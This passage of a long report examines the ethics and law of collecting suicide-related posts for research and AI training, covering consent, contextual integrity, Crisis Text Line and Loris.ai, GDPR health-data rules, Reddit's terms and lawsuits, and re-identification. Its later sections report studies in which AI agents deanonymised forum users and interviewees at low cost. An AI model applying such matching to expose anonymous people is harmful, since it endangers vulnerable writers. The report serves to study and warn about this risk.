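The invented author certainly knew that strangers would read the post, but people often misjudge what posting online involves. Benton and colleagues cite focus groups in which Twitter users underestimated how long posts last, how far they travel and what computers can do with them. Researchers sometimes compare the internet to a public park, where anyone may watch the passers-by, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* cautions that public and private are much harder to separate online. A closer comparison might be a support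 group that meets in the park. Its members accept that someone on the next bench may overhear them, but they haven't agreed to be recorded, permanently transcribed and individually scored for risk. The fact that a post is public is a good reason to think that reading it is harmless, but a much weaker reason to think the same of storing and labelling it.

The claim that asking for consent would cause distress combines two worries. One is that a message from a research team could frighten someone who is in crisis when it arrives, which is a reason to wait before asking. The other is that the person might be upset to learn what the team is doing. That is a reason to think they would refuse, and a team can't treat a likely refusal as grounds for not asking.

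Someone in acute crisis may also be unable to weigh a consent form, and many throwaway accounts are abandoned before their owners feel better. This incapacity undermines any agreement given at the time, including accepting Reddit's terms when the account was created, but it doesn't show that the author would have agreed. The team could consult the forum's moderators or people who posted in the past and have recovered. They can't consent on the author's behalf, but they can say which uses would feel like a betrayal, and the team can drop those.

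The potential benefit is serious. When Benton and colleagues wrote, suicide was killing more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, and they count deaths among the consequences of not doing research. But one more dataset helps prevent suicide only if it improves a classifier that somebody then uses, with help available for the people it identifies. The people who wrote the posts may never be among those it identifies.

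Using posts without consent may, however, harm the people who write them. If people learn that outsiders are archiving r/SuicideWatch, some will write less openly and others will stop writing. Critics raised similar objections in 2014 to Samaritans Radar, a British app that scanned tweets for signs of distress. It is uncertain how many people would leave a forum over a research dataset. But even a small effect would matter, because someone who posts there to avoid burdening friends and family may have no obvious replacement for the forum.

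Disguising who wrote the posts protects the writers from exposure, if it works, but it doesn't resolve objections to the use itself. Kaplan, quoted in Relias Media's *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry*, points out that people may not want to take part even in public health research, and that other organisations may later obtain the data for purposes nobody foresaw. Disguise can make such reuse easier, because once the names are gone, a company that wants the text for a commercial product has nobody to ask for consent and may conclude that it doesn't need to. A team can reduce that risk with a contract that bars commercial use, but only for copies it controls.

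### Contextual integrity

Much of the disagreement comes from treating information as simply public or private. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. It can be proper for a doctor to share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but improper to share the same diagnosis with the patient's employer.

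In the invented post, the author hints at their own wish to be dead. The recipients are people on a peer-support forum, and the terms of sharing include the forum's rules against abuse and "tough love". The author shares this in exchange for calm company. When a research team copies the post, both the recipient and the terms change. The team gives no company in return, and it keeps the post after the author has deleted the account.

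Under contextual integrity, a change like this counts against the new use but doesn't settle the matter. The next step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the original setting at least as well as the old one did. Suppose the forum's moderators train a small classifier to find unanswered posts so that a volunteer can reply. The author of a post didn't expect software to process it, but the moderators are using it for nearly the purpose the author had in writing it. A university dataset on suicide prevention is further from that purpose. Training a sales assistant to sound patient with angry customers is further still, even if the data contain no names and the company has a valid licence.

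The test is vague when members of a community disagree about its norms, and people on an online forum may never have discussed research. It can also favour existing habits over useful new ones. But it gives the ethics board better questions than "Is it public?" and explains why people can accept one use of a message and be furious about another.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis, free and at any hour. It used the conversations internally to help its counsellors, and researchers soon asked for access. danah boyd, a former chair of its board, has described feeling uneasy that the organisation was not sharing what it learned with others who could use it.

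Crisis Text Line took more care than most. It used a foundation grant to set up a pilot programme for sharing anonymised data with academics for non-commercial work. A committee of outside researchers and technology experts vetted the proposals, and researchers also needed approval from their own ethics boards. Pisani and colleagues described the programme in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2019, and a medical informatics yearbook selected the article as one of its best papers. Texters learned about the sharing through a link to the terms of service.

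In November 2021 Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, published a 13-page open letter objecting to that link as a form of consent. He also pointed out that Crisis Text Line had created a for-profit subsidiary, Loris.ai, and licensed data to it for training customer service AI. Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, to widespread anger. A commissioner of the Federal Communications Commission wrote to both organisations demanding that they stop. Three days after the story, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data, though deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

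boyd later wrote that people who came in crisis "were not consenting to be studied" and that she had known nobody would read the terms. Eysenbach agrees that a link doesn't amount to informed consent but defends the academic programme, because ethics boards can waive consent for de-identified data and outsiders had reviewed the proposals. He edited and published the journal that ran the 2019 paper, so he isn't a neutral judge, though his account includes the criticisms. In his view, the organisation's cardinal mistake was to say that it would never share data with commercial entities and then change course. The members of the ethics committee who wrote the paper were apparently not consulted about Loris.

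The case fits contextual integrity closely. Even without anyone re-identifying a texter, people felt betrayed because of who received the conversations and why. The case also shows that an ethics committee can protect people only from proposals that reach it.

The invented author wrote a forum post for anyone to read, whereas a person texting a crisis line writes to one organisation in confidence. A university that copies the post therefore breaks no promise of its own. But the texters at least had terms that mentioned research, and they had contacted the organisation that decided to share their words, while the invented author has never heard of the university.

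### When refusal is discriminatory

Resnik and colleagues wrote in 2020 that rejecting technological research on mental health out of anxiety, without carefully considering the relevant guidelines, "is, in itself, a breach in ethics". Kelly, Spaderna and colleagues, including Resnik, quote the passage in *Can language use in social media help* (2021). Resnik and his colleagues call such refusals discriminatory and compare them to the neglect of women in heart research and of minorities in clinical trials. If boards routinely approve projects on diabetes but reject equally careful projects on suicide because the topic frightens them, people who are suicidal lose the benefits of research.

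The argument rightly objects to unexamined refusals, and a board that says no should be able to name the harm it expects and what would reduce it. But Resnik and colleagues also say that going without careful ethical review is obviously unacceptable, so they don't support a team that wants to skip it. The comparison with heart research also fits poorly with using posts without consent, because the remedy there was to invite women into trials with their consent. By analogy, researchers should invite people who have been suicidal to take part and stop treating them as too fragile to ask.

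Kelly and colleagues favour this approach themselves. Their donation project on schizophrenia and depression enrolled more than 4,500 people, and 82% of those who began the process completed it and contributed social media data. Comtois and colleagues got a far lower yield, but they asked more of their participants. Donation still leaves out people like the invented author, who would probably never sign up. A board has to decide whether leaving them out is an injustice or a way of respecting their choice, and the charge of discrimination doesn't settle that.

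### The autism classifier

One team decided after publication that it had asked too little. Its original 2024 paper described a classifier for detecting autism from tweets, with the stated aim of providing cheap screening for people who have trouble getting a diagnosis. The team had collected 6,515,470 tweets from 2014 to 2022, some by people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic and described themselves as autistic or neurodiverse in their profiles, and others by a control group. It encrypted the user IDs and removed other identifying details. The version that classified whole profiles had an F1 score of 0.805, and the one that classified single tweets was right 73% of the time.

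Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues rewrote much of the original paper's framing in *Addendum* (July 2024). They named the lack of explicit consent as the paper's main limitation and said they had deleted the data and models after the analysis and never shared them. They warned that insurers could use such a classifier to profile people, colleges and employers to screen applicants, and governments to monitor citizens. They also recommended that researchers pause work on predicting autism from social media until they had found ways to get consent at scale and asked autistic people whether they wanted such tools.

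The paper is still in print as a case study of what public data make possible. It includes the search terms, model design and results, so a capable programmer could build a similar tool. Deletion removed one copy of the tool and meant the team no longer held the tweets, but it couldn't give users the chance they had missed to decide whether their posts were used.

Nearly all of this applies to suicide classifiers. A list of suicidal people would be at least as useful to an employer or insurer as a list of autistic people. The case for suicide research is stronger in one respect, because someone whose warning signs are missed can die within days, whereas a late autism diagnosis is rarely an emergency. That urgency supports building a classifier for people who can offer help, but it doesn't excuse failing to consult the community first, which would have taken far less work than collecting 6.5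 million tweets.

### What users say

Surveys give mixed results, and the wording of the question matters. Jaiswal and colleagues cite a survey by Williams and colleagues in which 84% of respondents were not at all or only slightly concerned about universities using their tweets. *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019), however, reports that people online generally don't approve of being studied without consent. It cites, among other studies, Fiesler and Proferes's 2018 survey of 268 Twitter users, most of whom felt that researchers shouldn't use tweets without permission. These results are compatible, because someone can be fairly relaxed about research and still expect researchers to ask.

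In a 2004 experiment by Hudson and Bruckman, researchers gave 766 people in chatrooms the chance to opt in to a study, and four did. Some of the others presumably objected, and some just ignored the message. Teams that want to skip consent can cite this as proof that asking doesn't work, but their critics can respond that it proves silence isn't agreement.

Smaller studies asked people to explain their views. Ford and colleagues found four, with 232 participants altogether:

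| Participants | What they thought |
|---|---|
| 26 users of a British diabetes forum | Researchers could use combined data; no consensus on individual posts |
| 26 Americans, on monitoring depression through Twitter | Fairly positive, provided that researchers combined the data |
| 48 Australians aged 13 to 14 | Open to research with appropriate consent and confidentiality |
| 132 older American adolescents whose Facebook profiles researchers had identified | Mostly positive; those with concerns were often confused about privacy settings |

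People seem to be reassured when data is combined. That is a fair description of a study that counts how often a word appears, but it fits a suicide classifier less well, because the classifier is trained on thousands of posts together in order to pick out individuals.

Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 studies in *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media* and found that people's views depended partly on the expected benefits and the researcher's affiliation. Eysenbach cites research in 12 European countries in which people generally distrusted commercial uses of health data more than pure research. The 84% figure may therefore not apply when a company uses the posts.

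None of these samples consists of people who have posted about suicide. The closest is the *#BeSeen* study of self-harm images, in which most participants wanted the chance to consent. The opinions that matter most are those of people who once wrote a crisis post and are now well enough to discuss it. A useful survey would ask them separately about specific uses, such as a moderator's tool, a university dataset and a commercial assistant. It should recruit through several routes, because people who left a forum in anger about research won't see an invitation posted there.

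### Three ethics statements from 2026

Recent papers show how much the formal process varies. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested how well AI systems grade the severity of posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) collected memes about suicide from another Reddit forum. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese group chats on Telegram, a messaging service.

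| | Krishnan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 516 posts | 1,049 memes | 258,228 messages by 1,406 users in 20 open groups |
| Ethics review | Exempt, according to MIT | Approved by the University of Melbourne | None mentioned in the ethics statement |
| Authors' consent | No contact with authors | Not sought | Not mentioned in the ethics statement |
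| Sharing | Post IDs and labels, for named researchers under an agreement | Labels and a download script, for approved academics | On request, for accredited mental health and suicide-prevention institutions |

The amount of review doesn't match the sensitivity of the material. People usually make memes to be shared, so they probably expect a wide audience, yet the meme project is the one with a stated committee approval. The posts on r/SuicideWatch are much closer to the invented author's post. Krishnan and colleagues report that MIT found their study "exempt (non-human-subjects research)", which merges two categories that the Common Rule keeps separate. MIT reasoned that the content was public and de-identified and that the team had no contact with anyone. The team used the posts as written, with no automated redaction, so "de-identified" can't mean that someone had removed personal details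 from the text.

The Telegram groups are the hardest case. Wang and colleagues found invitation links on X and Reddit and kept groups that anyone could enter without verifying their identity. The groups were technically open, but people in a group chat talk to the others in it, often for months, and are likely to have a much smaller audience in mind than someone posting on Reddit. The team replaced user and group IDs with irreversible codes and limits who can have the data. These measures protect the people in the groups, but only after their messages have been collected. The ethics statement's only justification for collecting them is that the groups were public.

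Krishnan and colleagues have the best answer to the problem of withdrawal. They share post IDs instead of text, so a researcher who obtains the dataset later has to fetch each post from Reddit, and any post its author has since deleted will be missing. They accept these gaps so that people can change their minds. The invented author could use this protection by deleting the post, even without hearing of the study, but that wouldn't undo tests the team has already run.

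In those tests, all three teams ran their material through commercial AI services, including models from OpenAI and Google, so the companies' systems processed the disclosures too. The companies' terms determine what they may keep. None of the three teams discusses the companies' involvement in its ethics statement, although someone who would accept university researchers reading their post might well object to sending it to an AI company.

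## Checking data-protection law and platform rules

An ethics board's approval doesn't make it lawful to hold the posts. European data-protection law applies separately, and it is much stricter about publicly posted text than the US research rules are. Wherever the team works, the terms of the site that hosts the posts also apply.

### Why a crisis post is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. Both cover information about any identifiable living person. Even a throwaway username is an online identifier, and the text of a post may reveal who wrote it. The GDPR can also apply to a team outside Europe that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, and a Reddit post rarely reveals where its author lives.

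Article 9 prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. According to the draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators, these categories include sensitive information that someone could deduce from the data or has inferred from it. The invented author's "Everyone would be fine without me" therefore qualifies, even though the author mentions no diagnosis. If an annotator labels the post "high risk", the label is new health data about the author.

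To use health data, a team needs both an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and one of the regulation's ordinary legal bases for using personal data. Companies usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires them to weigh their reasons against the interests of the people concerned. A legitimate interest doesn't lift Article 9's prohibition on using health data, a point missing from much of the public argument about AI training.

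### Explicit consent

Consent is the most straightforward exception. The EDPB would let people agree to a whole area of research when the exact projects aren't known yet, or agree to each project as it comes up. A data-donation site such as OurDataHelps could use either method.

Reddit's terms, as quoted in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), give Reddit a licence that includes training AI models on users' content. But someone who accepts those terms to open an account hasn't explicitly agreed to let a university or an AI company use their posts about their suicidal thoughts.

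### Data "manifestly made public"

Article 9 also has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly in two disputes involving Meta, Facebook's owner, so even posts on an open forum may not qualify.

The CJEU (2023) considered Meta's practice of linking people's activity on other websites and apps to their Facebook accounts. It held that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public. What a user types or clicks there is manifestly public only if the user explicitly chose beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people.

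The invented author more plausibly made that choice than someone whose visit a cookie recorded. Posting on r/SuicideWatch is deliberate, and the author used a throwaway account precisely because a brother might see the post. But the EDPB tells researchers to check a platform's settings and verify that users can post publicly only after adjusting them. An open subreddit has no such step, because everything on it is public. The ruling doesn't settle whether choosing the forum is enough, and it is hard to say that someone who has been awake in distress since 3 a.m. chose with "full knowledge".

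Using a throwaway account also limits what the author made public. The author published the text but took care not to reveal who was thinking about suicide, so a team that linked the throwaway to the author's main account would be using something the author had hidden. The safest reading is that the exception covers only the post as written. That is a problem for anyone building a classifier, because the exception then wouldn't cover a "high risk" label the team added.

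In the other dispute, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had sued Meta over its handling of his data. While the case was under way, he mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The CJEU accepted that he might have made that fact public and left the question to the Austrian judges, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*. But the court ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that his statement didn't allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertising.

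This matters because many suicide classifiers use everything a person has posted, not just the crisis post. The other posts were public too, so the analogy with Schrems isn't exact. Still, one post on r/SuicideWatch doesn't entitle a team to use the person's whole history, and the team would have to justify using the other posts separately.

The exception does not cover posts about other people. If a woman writes that her brother is suicidal, the post contains his health data, but he did not publish it. A team relying on this exception would have to find and remove such posts first.

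In one encouraging example from the EDPB, a psychology institute studies young adults' well-being using health information from public social media profiles. It can do so because the profiles were private by default and the users chose to make them public. The institute also replaces identifying details with codes, tells people about the study through the platform and lets them object. In the US, by contrast, a project can lose its exemption from ethics review if researchers contact people. European researchers can skip individual messages when these would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.

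### Scientific research

The research exception is probably the best one for a university, but it applies only if EU or national law authorises the use of health data and requires safeguards, so a team can't claim it just by calling its work research. Countries including Germany, France and Denmark have such laws, but the conditions vary.

The UK's research exception requires the research to be in the public interest and unlikely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. Outside approved medical research, the team also can't use the data to make decisions about particular people. A British team might therefore use the exception to train a classifier on the posts, but it couldn't use the exception to score the people who wrote them and contact those with high scores.

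The EDPB's draft lists six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and well-being, and the potential to contribute something new. Researchers can presume that a project with all six qualifies, but they must justify a project that lacks any of them. The consultation on the draft closed on June 25, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board close consultation on guidelines* (2026).

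A company's work can qualify as scientific research. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, goes through ethics review and publishes the results. In another, a retailer that analyses its customers for marketing doesn't qualify. An AI company that trains an in-house suicide detector falls between the two, closer to the retailer if it publishes nothing.

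Researchers who qualify still have to use anonymous data if it is good enough for the purpose, and coded data if it isn't. They can refuse a request to delete someone's data only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one post from a set of 10,000 will hardly ever do that.

### Models trained on unlawful data

According to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, regulators can fine a developer that has trained a model on unlawfully used personal data and order it to delete that data. If deleting only that data isn't possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate.

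The original breach may also make later use of the model unlawful, depending largely on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, regulators decide case by case, and another company that deploys the model should first check how the developer built it. If the chance of extracting anyone's data from the model is insignificant, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make that use unlawful. This creates an uncomfortable incentive, because a developer could break the law in collecting crisis posts and, if nobody stops it in time, end up with a model it can lawfully run.

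### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their own version on October 21, 2026. It includes a new article allowing developers to use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many already do this, but whether current law allows it is disputed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The member states also want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so throwaway accounts wouldn't lose protection through a narrower one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

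None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October. Privacy campaigners are angry about the change, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation".

The new article would do less for crisis posts than either side suggests, because legitimate interest doesn't lift the prohibition on using health data. The Commission's 2025 proposal included a separate exception for sensitive data in AI training, but it was meant for data that remain despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. It would help a company that found some r/SuicideWatch posts in a huge web crawl, but not one that collected them deliberately.

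### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 9. Its main health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. If the invented author told a therapist "everyone would be fine without me", HIPAA would normally protect the therapist's record of it, but it doesn't protect the same words posted on Reddit.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers mental health information held by ordinary businesses, including information they infer, and lets individuals sue. But it excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, and public-interest research overseen by an ethics board. Forum posts will often fall under one of these exclusions. The law matters more for private conversations with an assistant, because they haven't been published. California's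 chatbot law regulates how a service responds to users in crisis, not what text a developer may train on.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data the company had improperly collected from children. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing sensitive data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The easiest cases involve a broken promise, but a company that copies a stranger's post never promised that person anything. The FTC also has little authority over non-profit universities.

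### Reddit's rules

Reddit published its first Public Content Policy in May 2024. Commercial users have to pay for access under individually negotiated deals, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). They can't archive deleted content or use posts to build identities for background checks. Google and OpenAI signed licences that year.

Academic researchers can apply to a separate non-commercial programme, which Reddit is building with OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers beta program is growing* lists health communication among the topics people are already studying. Researchers can also use Reddit's data interface, which is free for non-commercial use. Xpoz (2026), a vendor with an interest in making the free option look bad, reports that new users have needed manual approval since late 2025, each listing stops at 1,000 items and historical data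 is unavailable. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, a research lab's assessment, likewise found that the interface doesn't give access to all public content.

Older datasets weren't subject to these limits. Chen and colleagues took memes posted between 2018 and 2022 from Pushshift, an outside archive that Reddit has restricted to forum moderators since 2023. Permission to download posts may not include permission to train on them. Reddit's 2023 API terms gave no right to train a machine-learning model on content without the consent of its owner, usually the person who wrote it. A university should get written permission specifically to train the classifier.

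Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* reports that Reddit also prohibits licensees from using posts that users have deleted. A licensee will struggle to apply that rule to a model it has already trained.

### The scraping lawsuits

Reddit went to court in California in 2025 to enforce its rules, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts without permission to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, ruling that all five of Reddit's claims rested on something other than copyright, such as broken terms of access, strain on its servers and interference with its privacy commitments to users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order decides only where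 the case is heard. It still matters for AI companies, because fair use, their main defence in copyright cases, is not a defence to breach of contract.

In a separate suit, Reddit accuses Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, a scraping company, of taking posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit directly. A federal judge in Manhattan let most of the suit proceed in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Critics such as Techdirt, in *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), see the suit as a threat to everyone else who copies public web pages, including researchers.

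The people who wrote the posts aren't parties to either suit. If Reddit wins, it gets the damages and can still license the same posts to someone else.

Breaking Reddit's terms, breaking the law and wronging the author can therefore each happen without the others. A researcher who exceeds a download limit to build a tool that the forum's moderators asked for has broken the terms, but may have wronged nobody. A company that buys a licence has Reddit's permission, but Reddit can't waive the author's rights under the GDPR. And an American company could perhaps comply with both the terms and the law while using the posts to make a sales bot sound caring, which most of the people who wrote them would presumably hate.

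### Example: two requests for the same 10,000 posts

A German university wants 10,000 posts from r/SuicideWatch to train a classifier and publish the results. A company wants the same posts to improve an assistant it sells in Europe and the US.

| | What the university must show | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A public-interest task set by law, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the authors' interests | Usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the authors' interests |
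| Health-data exception | That German research law covers the project and the team has the required safeguards | That the work is genuine research covered by national law, or that each author manifestly made the data public |
| Need | Why fewer posts, or donated and generated text, won't do | The same, for this particular product |
| Notice | How authors can learn of the project and object, or why telling each of them is disproportionate | The same |
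| Reddit | Approved research access that permits training | A commercial licence that covers this use |
| Deleted posts | That it removes them from its copy | The same, plus a plan for models already trained |
| US law | Little beyond ethics review, if it works with an American partner | That it keeps its privacy promises and that any state health-data law permits the use |

Need may be the hardest thing for both applicants to show. The CJEU accepts legitimate interest only if the developer couldn't reasonably achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means. Ghanadian and colleagues needed only 30% of their real data once they added generated posts, so a regulator could reasonably ask why either applicant needs 10,000 posts if 3,000 might do. Each applicant should have tested this on a smaller sample before asking for the rest.

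The university has a plausible case if it gets through that. The company's case is weak unless it does the work as open research, even if it pays Reddit more. It could fund the university's project and use the published findings, much as the start-up in the EDPB's example does. To use the posts themselves, it would need its own exception for health data and its own licence. Reddit's non-commercial terms might prevent the university from giving it even the trained classifier.

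## Protecting authors from being identified

The invented author chose a throwaway account because a brother knew about the main one. A research team with every approval and licence it needs can still expose the author to the brother by printing a sentence he recognises. Re-identification means linking a supposedly anonymous text to its author's account or real identity, and either link can hurt someone who has written about suicide. A person whose relatives find the account may have to abandon it, and perhaps the forum too, even if their name never becomes public.

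Authors can be exposed in three ways. Someone can search for a phrase quoted in a paper and find the original post. Someone can combine personal details, each harmless by itself, until they fit only one person. And a model trained on the posts can repeat part of one in its output.

### Quotations that lead back to a post

In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tried to find the original messages behind the quotations in 22 research reports that claimed to disguise the Reddit users they quoted. Reagle found sources for all three reports that removed usernames but quoted people word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that claimed to have reworded their quotations.

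In these figures, a report counts as a failure if any of its sources was found. Reagle located 38 of the 41 individual sources in the verbatim reports and about 53 of the 135 in the reworded ones. Rewording made sources much harder to find, but an author whose post appeared in a reworded report still had roughly a 40% chance of being traceable.

Many of the failures were careless. One report added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another changed little except the punctuation. A third reworded its quotations well enough to defeat a search but printed the titles of the threads they came from. Some teams meant to disguise everything but lost track during revisions. A member of one such team told Reagle that they had probably each thought someone else was doing the paraphrasing. Another team said it quoted only throwaway accounts, but its sample included people explaining why they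 had not used a throwaway.

Reagle also found posts that users had since deleted, because outside archives had kept copies. Researchers can therefore republish a post without knowing that its author has deleted it.

The reports whose quotes were hardest to trace often drew on a dozen or more forums, or on many years of posts, so any one sentence was surrounded by plenty of similar text. Suicide research rarely has that protection. Krishnan and colleagues state that they collected their r/SuicideWatch posts during one week in May 2026. Giving the dates is good scientific reporting, but it would make any sentence quoted from the collection much easier to find.

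Reagle and Gaur (2022), in *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources*, advise researchers to be vague about dates and forums, replace unusual words, and rebuild sentences instead of swapping in synonyms. They also suggest keeping a spreadsheet of every quotation and its disguise, and searching for the disguised versions before publication. The search matters most because it is the only way to check that the other steps worked. A disguise that passes this search may still fail later. Reddit made its own search less literal in 2022, and language models can match sentences that share a meaning but hardly any words.

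Rewording a post also damages it as evidence. If a paper changes "I'm not going to do anything tonight" to "I'm safe at the moment", it removes the worrying word, "tonight". A team can instead illustrate a point with an invented post, labelled as invented, but readers then have to trust that it resembles the real ones.

Researchers seem to be getting better at protecting authors, after a poor start. Of 727 Reddit studies published up to 2020, 28.5% used exact quotations and only 2.5% said they had paraphrased, according to a review cited by Reagle. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how language models respond to distress, paraphrases every example it prints. However, it uses 1,307 posts, and paraphrasing the printed examples protects only the people who wrote them.

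Reagle knew of no case in which a research report had led to a user being harmed. That is somewhat reassuring, but a user whose family recognised a quotation from their posts would have little reason to tell the researchers.

### Details that identify a person

Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) explains that matching people by such details used to require tidy data, expertise and a lot of labour, and that most anonymous accounts were not worth the effort of identifying. AI agents that can search the web have made such matching much easier.

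In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers already knew who the users were because each had linked to their LinkedIn profile. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked the agent to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

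The team also tested the agent on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of the 25 who posted about academic life (52%), with 72% precision, and 9 of the 36 who had asked for career advice (25%), with 90% precision.

These people were easier to identify than a careful user would be. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they chose people who had already revealed their identities. The academics had usernames containing their real names, and the career group had posted their own LinkedIn pages. People who do that have little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a university elsewhere, unlike the invented author, who was hiding from a brother. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and chose not to try to identify Reddit or Hacker News users who were actually anonymous.

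Most crisis posters have also written much less, and a throwaway account with a single post gives an investigator very little information for identifying its author. In another experiment, the team split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, then tried to match each user's two halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

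Main accounts are more exposed. The team took Reddit users with at least 200 comments over at least three years, split each user's history into two parts a year apart, and tried to match each user's two parts among 10,000 candidates. It could match about a third of the users with 99% precision. Someone who opens a new account to leave an old one behind may still be linked to the old one if they write a lot on both.

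In the Hacker News test, the agent also confidently gave the wrong name for 25 people. With crisis posts, each such mistake would mean wrongly identifying someone who had no connection to the post as suicidal.

### People who believed they were anonymous

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent matched six of these to specific publications. Some were theses, which have one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

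Li asked Anthropic to take the transcripts down and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Interviewees can at least take such a warning into account before speaking, but it would come too late for someone whose forum post was collected three years after they wrote it.

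Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection, though they had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right. Scientists are unusually easy to find because their work is public and distinctive. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that held up to checking, or 3.4%. This rate is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary people than any of the higher figures. But even a rate of 1% would mean 500 identifiable posts in a collection of 50,000 crisis posts.

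The same problem affects conversations with assistants. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker could link at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a dataset of coding conversations, and for about 10% in the more general WildChat dataset. These results allow a 10% false acceptance rate, meaning that one in ten wrong pairings would also be accepted as a match. With thousands of candidates, false matches would greatly outnumber true ones unless the attacker had other evidence.

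### What mental-health conversations give away

Testing these methods on real crisis posts would mean either identifying people who want to stay anonymous or asking them for their names. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* by simulating conversations. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about their troubles. They instructed the model to keep personal information private by default.

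A second model then read each chat and tried to fill in 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling. It recovered between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 chats revealed at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health. That is expected in a chat about mental health, but the facts about age and work are the ones that could identify the person. Longer chats did not clearly reveal more, so keeping a conversation short may not help much.

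The study measured what a reader can infer but did not try to identify anyone. It also can't show how cautious real people are, because a language model determined what each person would give away. The number of people who fit an inferred profile depends on the details in it.

### Example: four details in one post

This post is invented, and so is the town:

> I'm 20, second year of vet nursing in Calderwick. Dad died in March and I've stopped going in. I can't really picture third year.

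Suppose Calderwick has 120,000 residents. The shares below are assumptions, each applied to the people left in the row above.

| Detail | Assumed share | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Calderwick | | 120,000 |
| Is 20 years old | 1.5% | 1,800 |
| Studies veterinary nursing | 1% | 18 |
| Lost their father within the past year | 0.5% | 0.09 |

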